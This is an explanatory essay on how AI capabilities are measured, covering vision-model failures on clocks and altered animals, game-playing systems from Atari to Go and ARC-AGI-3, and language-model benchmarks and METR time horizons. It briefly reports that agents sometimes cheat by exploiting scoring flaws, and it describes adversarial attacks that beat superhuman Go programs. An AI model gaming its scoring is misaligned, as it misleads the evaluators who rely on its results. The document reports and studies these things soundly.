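Multimodal language models are far more capable than the classifiers of 2018, but they still make errors on easy pictures that no attacker has altered. The best-measured case is reading an analogue clock. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a set of 180 clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best of eleven models read 13.3% correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. A year later the best model read 66.7% correctly.

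Both scores come from a demanding test. For the main question, a model must say whether the clock shows a valid time and, if it does, give every value on the face, which can include seconds and the date, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page. When ClockBench appeared, The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out that GPT-4o had scored 54.8% on an earlier test that mixed clocks with gauges. But ClockBench's difficulty doesn't excuse the models' scores, because people got about nine in ten right on it.

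Other tests show similar weaknesses. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, the systems tested got the positions of clock hands right less than a quarter of the time at best. Removing the second hand didn't help, which suggests that clutter on the dial wasn't the problem. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read only 22.0% of clean clock images to within a minute and 41.0% to within five.

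The errors also tend toward one time, ten past ten. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains that advertisers usually set watches to ten past ten because buyers find it attractive, so photographs of clocks show that time far too often. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than 20% of the real-world clock images it was shown. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) asked 20 current image generators for clocks showing other times, and about a quarter of the dials still showed ten past ten.

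The newest comparison comes from *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, in which Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time, then had three AI systems read them. Two were general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the third was ItsAboutTime, a small network built only to read clocks. A clock passed if a system's reading put both hands within 6 degrees of the requested positions, which is one minute for the minute hand.

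| Reader | Clocks passed, quarter-hours | Clocks passed, other times |
|---|---|---|
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

The generator drew some clocks wrongly, so these scores don't measure reading alone. Three people who read a sample of the quarter-hour clocks passed 75.3% of them. But ItsAboutTime passed the same share in both columns, so the generator was probably about as accurate at times like 4:37 as at quarter-hours like 4:30. The drops of 21 points for GPT-5.6 and 16 for Claude Opus 5 must then come mostly from reading errors. At a quarter-hour the minute hand points at 12, 3, 6 or 9, so a model can succeed by recognising a familiar arrangement. At other times it has to work out an angle. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

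### Dogs with five legs

Models make a similar counting error when a familiar object has an unfamiliar number of parts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. On average, the models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time, which the paper attributes to answering from memory instead of inspecting the picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted correctly for none of the altered animals and for 10.4% of the flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes.

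Newer models do much better, but still not well. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 128 questions from this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got 50.8% right, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got 62.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, got 74.7%. The questions cover more than legs, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 2.12%. Luna and Haiku are not their developers' strongest models, which might score higher.

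Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen by having it study its own failures and propose changes to the way it received questions. Two proposals passed testing: an enlarged view of the picture and a step-by-step procedure for counting. Together they raised accuracy to 87.0% without changing the model itself. Writing the two changes into the model's parameters raised it to 91.1%. Ordinary training on example questions brought it only to about 76%.

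So Qwen could already count most of the altered parts when told to look carefully, but it didn't do so by default. This fits the explanation that the models answer from memory, and it is encouraging because adding an instruction is much easier than improving a model's vision. Still, 91.1% accuracy means about one wrong answer in eleven, on a test whose questions resembled those that guided the changes.

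### Shallow understanding, or a gap that closes?

Some people take such failures as proof that the models don't understand what they see. Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes a yearly review of AI, contrasts a 2025 gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a best ClockBench score of 50.6% and calls the pattern "jagged intelligence". One reply is that the gaps close as models grow. The best ClockBench score rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year, so a prediction that clock-reading was out of reach would now look wrong.

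The scores support the reply that gaps close, but they don't show that making models larger closes them. In *State Beyond Appearance*, an 8-billion-parameter model named Molmo2 read 39.4% of the clean clocks to within a minute, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen rose from 16.8% to 67.2% after training aimed at dials. Reasoning longer before answering doesn't reliably help either. On ClockBench's leaderboard from around the end of 2025, Qwen's largest model scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version that reasons at length first. Developers may have reached 66.7% partly by training on more clocks after the benchmark drew attention to them, but we can't tell from the published score.

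Whether an improvement carries over to unusual cases is a better test of understanding than the score itself. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, describes experiments in which Conde and colleagues bent clock faces out of shape or added arrows to the hands. People could still read the clocks easily, but the models often failed. GPT-5.6's trouble with times away from the quarter-hours also suggests limited understanding. However, Zhang and colleagues' changes to Qwen also raised its average by 6.1 points on five benchmarks that had not been used to choose those changes, so at least some of the improvement was general.

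The charge of shallowness is therefore a fair warning that success at hard mathematics is poor evidence that a model can read a pressure gauge. But the prediction that models will never learn to read one has a bad record. The gaps seem to close one at a time, often after somebody has noticed them. Anyone can check answers about clocks or legs at a glance, but somebody still has to look, and when a model is fully confident in its wrong answers, its confidence doesn't help them choose which of ten thousand pictures to check.

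## Games from Atari to superhuman Go

The rules of a game determine the score, so researchers can keep measuring a system after it plays better than anyone who might have judged it. Tests of image recognition, by contrast, depend on people to label what each photograph shows.

### Atari, and the tester who set the human score

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the next year, trained a program to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from around 1980. They described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The program received the screen's pixels and the score, and chose joystick actions. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, nobody designed features for it to look for, just as nobody had for AlexNet a year earlier.

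For each action *a* on a screen *s*, the program's network estimates how many points will follow. Call this estimate *Q*. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where *r* is the points just earned, *s′* is the next screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count a little less. Suppose the network expected 8 points from moving left. The move earns 1 point, and the network values the best action on the next screen at 10. With γ at 0.99 the target is 10.9, so training raises the estimate from 8 towards 10.9. Over many games, the value of a reward spreads backwards to the actions that led to it.

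DeepMind's fuller paper, published in *Nature* in 2015, covered 49 games. Twenty points is an excellent score in Pong and a dreadful one in Space Invaders, so the researchers put all the games on one scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7, a professional games tester 31.8 and the program 401.2. The program scored 399.5 points more than random play and the tester 30.1 more, so the program's margin was 1,327% of the tester's. The program's margin was at least 75% of the tester's in 29 of the 49 games.

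The percentages overstate how well the program played. The human tester had only about two hours of practice per game, and skilled people have reached the maximum Breakout score of 864 points. In Video Pinball the program scored 2,539%, largely because the tester barely beat random play (17,298 points against 16,257) and the percentage is calculated by dividing by that small difference. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0%. The player has to climb ladders and fetch a key before earning any points, and a program that starts by acting at random almost never gets that far, so it had no reward to learn from. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human score in all 57 games of a larger set, helped by what *Learning to Play* calls a meta-controller, which adjusted how the program learned in each game.

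### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each move a probability. It first learned to predict strong players' moves in 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

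A search combines the two. It starts from the current position, follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, and gets an estimate of the winning chances there. (AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough playout to the end of the game.) The search adds this number to the running average of every move on the path, then starts again from the top. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

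$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

*Q* is the move's average estimate so far, *P* is its probability from the policy network, *N* is how often the search has tried it, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is how often the search has tried all the moves together. The constant *c* sets how adventurous the search is. With *c* at 1 and 100 tries so far, three moves might stand like this (the numbers are invented):

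| Move | Policy probability | Tries | Average estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.15 | 29 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The search tries C next, even though C has the worst estimate, because that estimate rests on a single try. If the second try also gives 0.45, C's total drops to 0.62 and the search goes back to A. After many thousands of tries, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

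In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four of them.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players almost never played at that stage. One English-language commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and his colleague thought it was a mistake. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. Its search could still find it because the search gives each untried move a bonus that grows as it tries other moves.

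For a while, people couldn't check the move because it was too difficult to judge. The commentators knew the rules and could see the whole board, but they couldn't tell whether the move was good. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, was puzzled too, but came to admire the move as he studied the position. Anyone could tell who had won once Lee resigned after 211 moves.

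The win shows that AlphaGo's moves as a whole were good enough, but it is rather weak evidence about one move out of 211. AlphaGo might have won in spite of move 37. To judge the move itself, you would need many games from that position or a stronger program, and in 2016 nobody outside DeepMind had such a program.

The fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, shows why it would have been unwise to rely on AlphaGo's own evaluations instead. Lee's move 78 was another that AlphaGo had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, reported that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate dropped sharply only around move 87.

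### AlphaZero and learning without human games

AlphaGo had started from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started from random play and knew only the rules. Its single network gives both the move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result. In each position of a game against itself, AlphaZero runs the search, and the share of tries that each move receives gives a second, better set of probabilities, π. At the end the rules supply the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

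$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its initial move probabilities were close to the share of tries the search gave each move. In the table above, the search tried move B 29 times out of 100 but the network gave it a probability of only 0.15, so training would raise that probability towards 0.29. The next search starts from better probabilities and so finds better moves.

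AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess engines, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its training used no human judgement beyond the choice of method, and human ability did not limit how well it could play.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Go and chess players see the whole board and take turns. In StarCraft II, a war game, and Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map, players act continuously and see only part of the map. OpenAI's Dota program chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. It relied on what its network had learned, without searching through possible moves as AlphaGo did.

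DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned StarCraft II from human games and then played against a league of other versions of itself. Some of these were trained to find weaknesses in the main version, so that it couldn't succeed by beating only one style of play. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. It was not strictly superhuman, since the best players were in the remaining 0.2%.

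In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at Dota 2, by two games to none, after playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. But the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, so it still had weaknesses that self-play hadn't removed.

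### What players learned, and when chess engines stopped needing them

Once strong Go programs were publicly available, professionals began to study with them. They took up moves that teachers had long discouraged, such as invading a corner very early in the game. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after 2016, and new moves became more common. Players could raise their ratings simply by copying programs, but the program that rated them is still a far better judge of Go than any human.

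Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess that are missing from human games, and picked positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions and afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can learn to understand some superhuman play from well-chosen examples.

For some years people could also improve on a chess engine's play by working with it. Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue in 1997, promoted matches between players who each used an engine. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with engines. They knew when to doubt an engine and how to use one to check another.

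This advantage had probably disappeared from ordinary timed games by the middle or late 2010s, though nobody ran a controlled experiment to date its end. A person can improve on the engine's play only by overruling it, and has to be right more often than wrong when doing so. As engines' ratings rose hundreds of points above the world champion's, most decisions to overrule them became mistakes. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines for days on a single move, nearly all top games now end in draws, so any remaining human contribution is hard to see in the results. Teams of people and AI may do better in other work, where the person often has knowledge the AI lacks.

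### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned largely by AlphaZero's method and plays better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The attacker wins by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, in which large groups of stones form a ring and KataGo fails to defend them in time. It does not play Go well otherwise. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high until shortly before the loss, much as AlphaGo's did after Lee's 78th move.

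The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never practised against. People could also learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He said a human opponent would easily have noticed the danger.

This is an adversarial example in the form of a game. Go players couldn't judge how good AlphaGo's move 37 was when they saw it, but they can recognise KataGo's blunder before KataGo's own estimate changes. So people may still catch some of a superhuman system's errors. They hadn't found this one, though, despite years of playing and studying with KataGo. A program that searched for weaknesses found it, and people then understood it.

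The obvious repair is to train KataGo on the attack. Wang and colleagues report that the weakness survived such training, and a follow-up by Tseng and colleagues (2024), *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. In each case the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added hand-made examples of the positions to its training | 91% |
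| Researchers alternated attack and repair over several rounds | 81% |
| Researchers replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

Some of the repairs stopped the original attack. The new attackers mostly found variations on the same kind of position, which suggests that the programs had learned to recognise particular examples without learning what was wrong with them. The defenders also had two advantages that someone securing a system for more open-ended work lacks. Go has exact rules, and they knew what kind of attack to expect.

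### ARC-AGI-3: games that the player has never seen

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how quickly a system can work out an unfamiliar game. AlphaZero, by contrast, played millions of games of chess before it faced Stockfish. The 135 puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 are played on 64-by-64 grids and come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, people can solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% at release.

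Those two figures measure different things. People's 100% means that people finished every game, whereas the AI score also depends on how few actions the system needed. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with *L* levels of which the system completes the first *k*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{the smaller of } (1 + 2 + \dots + k) \text{ and } (1e_1 + 2e_2 + \dots + ke_k)}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

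Here *e*, the system's efficiency on a level, is the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the system used, with the result squared and then capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, so the levels of a three-level game have weights of 1, 2 and 3. If the baseline is 10 actions per level, a system that finishes the first level in 10 actions and the second in 20, then gets stuck, earns 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. A person who finished all three levels but took ten times as many actions as the baseline on each would score 1%.

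At release, the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's September account uses the median of the players who completed a level, which is easier to match.

Early systems often noticed what a control did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations was Breakout.

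Scores then rose very quickly. The table separates scores on ARC Prize's Standard harness from scores with a company's own features switched on. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game, and the Standard harness is the same for every company.

| System | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | |
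| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A Google model earned the March score, the best that The Decoder reported at the launch. For the last three systems, the higher scores match ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness. Their Standard scores are less certain because they come from a single news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

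### The 37 points between Astra's two scores

On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, the harness behind Astra's 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. Neither harness contains hints about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort, so its lower score there was evidently due mostly to a lack of memory.

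OpenAI had made this complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). (A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold rather than threefold, so those two figures probably come from different sets of games.) François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general settings open to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The distinction matters because Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had written for one known game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

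So the Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and the adapter score is better for judging what a customer's system can do. The adapter score is also fairer for comparing systems with people, who remember their last move without writing it down. But comparing one system's adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

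With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles, so Astra did better than a typical beginner, but the result is little evidence of how it compares with the best players. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while people received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

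The rise may not reflect only a general ability to learn new games. Developers of the later systems knew the format and could train on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In that test, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Some of the original difficulty may also have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37% at release, cleared every level. It took a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. The text versions lacked some of the spatial puzzles, so they may have been easier in other ways too.

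Still, the games in the test set were not public, so memorised answers can't easily explain the near-perfect scores. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but declines to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

Anyone can verify that Astra finished a level, since the game records it, but it is harder to find out why Astra made a particular move. In the notes it wrote while using the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which a patient reader can decipher with the game on screen. The adapter also relies on reasoning that OpenAI's system keeps hidden, even from ARC Prize, so outsiders can see less of the reasoning behind the 99.9% result with the adapter than behind the 62.7% result with the Standard harness.

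## Language models from GPT-2 to tasks that take a person days

Unlike games, writing and software have no fixed rules for scoring quality, so researchers have had to build tests for language models. They have had to replace many of these tests within a year or two because models reached the top scores. Between 2019 and 2026, leading models went from completing tasks that take a person about two seconds to completing tasks that take about a working week.

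### From GPT-2 to agents

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed that it could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article and had the model continue the text. By the usual automatic measure, which counts words shared with a human summary, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 could also stay on one subject for several paragraphs, as in an invented news story about a herd of unicorns in the Andes.

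GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues showed it solved addition problems and then gave it new ones. It got all the two-digit problems right, 80.4% of the three-digit ones and 9.3% of the five-digit ones. They also asked people to tell its short news articles from real ones. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they spotted articles from a deliberately bad model 86% of the time.

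GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass professional exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put it in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in about the bottom 10%. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) pointed out that this ranking compared GPT-4 with February's candidates, many of whom had failed the previous July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 48th among people who passed. GPT-4's score was high enough to pass regardless of the comparison group, but its place in the top 10% depended on comparing it with a weak group.

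In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes this reasoning useful by rewarding the kinds that lead to right answers. This method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

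By 2026 the leading models worked largely as agents that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Tests by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, include several research-engineering problems that it estimates would take a skilled person eight hours. One is to turn GPT-2 into a working chatbot using reinforcement learning. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, failed every time, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, always succeeded.

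### A billion times the computation of AlexNet

Much of this progress came with larger training runs. For a language model, a good estimate of the arithmetic involved is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate the correction. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3.15 × 10²³.

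The other figures below are from a database of AI models kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The figures for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are estimates by outsiders, because the developers did not publish the numbers.

| Model | Year | Operations in training | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 670,000 |
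| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

That is a fivefold increase per year for nearly 13 years, or a doubling about every five months. Some 2026 models have probably used more than Grok 4 did.

Training computation is easy to compare across very different systems, but it is a weak guide to what they can do, because better methods let later models do more with the same amount. The table also leaves out the computation models use while answering, which is large for reasoning models.

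### How benchmarks end

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

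The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. Some models had presumably lost marks for right answers before the correction. But most of the rise must be real if Tier 4 had errors at about the same rate as the rest, because more than half of its original problems would then have been sound, and the best model of July 2025 failed nearly all of those too.

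Faulty answer keys did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of programming for about two years. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A system reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests to check the change. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

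A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. Scoring higher takes luck, a good guess about what a faulty test will accept, or a memory of the answer. Similarly, the top scores on ImageNet's old labels depend on repeating the labellers' mistakes. People had checked both benchmarks, but they found the errors mainly when models became good enough that their remaining "failures" were worth examining closely.

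### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

If each test lasts only a year or two, comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra requires linking tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, using a method explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Suppose GPT-4 has taken only easy tests and GPT-5 only hard ones. Their scores can't be compared directly, but if o1 has taken both kinds, its scores show how much harder the hard tests are.

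The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It then predicts that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns a gap in predicted reward into a chance of being preferred. A model scores 50% where its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A high α means that the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of capability. The capabilities below are from Ho and colleagues, and the two benchmarks are invented, both with a slope of 4:

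| Model | Capability | Score, difficulty 2 | Score, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 actual scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that gave predictions closest to those scores. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

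Since only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On this scale, Epoch's tables list GPT-4 at 125.8 (March 2023), o1 at 142.3 (December 2024), GPT-5 at 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra at 167 (September 2026). The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

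A single number doesn't show how models differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark about recognising places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Anthropic keeps a similar index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic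 in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Timing people to measure models

METR's time horizon shows how a model compares with a person, which an index value of 167 doesn't, by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how data has to change format and write a program to convert it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

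Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, for a total of 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful human attempt.

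Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR looks for cheating by hand, with language models and with keyword searches, and several people then review the suspect runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. If *p* is its chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the fitted curve is

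$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, which makes *h* the 50% time horizon. The exponent β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. (Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which is how METR describes it.)

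### Reading Claude Opus 4.5's curve

On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These two numbers fix the whole curve. In minutes, *h* is 289, and at 27 minutes the odds are 4, so 4 = (289/27)^β. This gives β = 0.585, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest follows by calculation:

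| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 minute | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 40 hours | 2 to 7 | 22% |

A model with a horizon of under five hours should therefore still complete about one in three tasks that take a person two working days. The same curve gives it a 99% horizon of only seven seconds, though this figure is extrapolated, not measured. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with faulty answers on far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

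Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. For Opus 4.5, its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that determined most of the 2025 horizon estimates. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to.

The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Neither version is obviously right, and the difference is a fair indication of how much the choice of curve matters.

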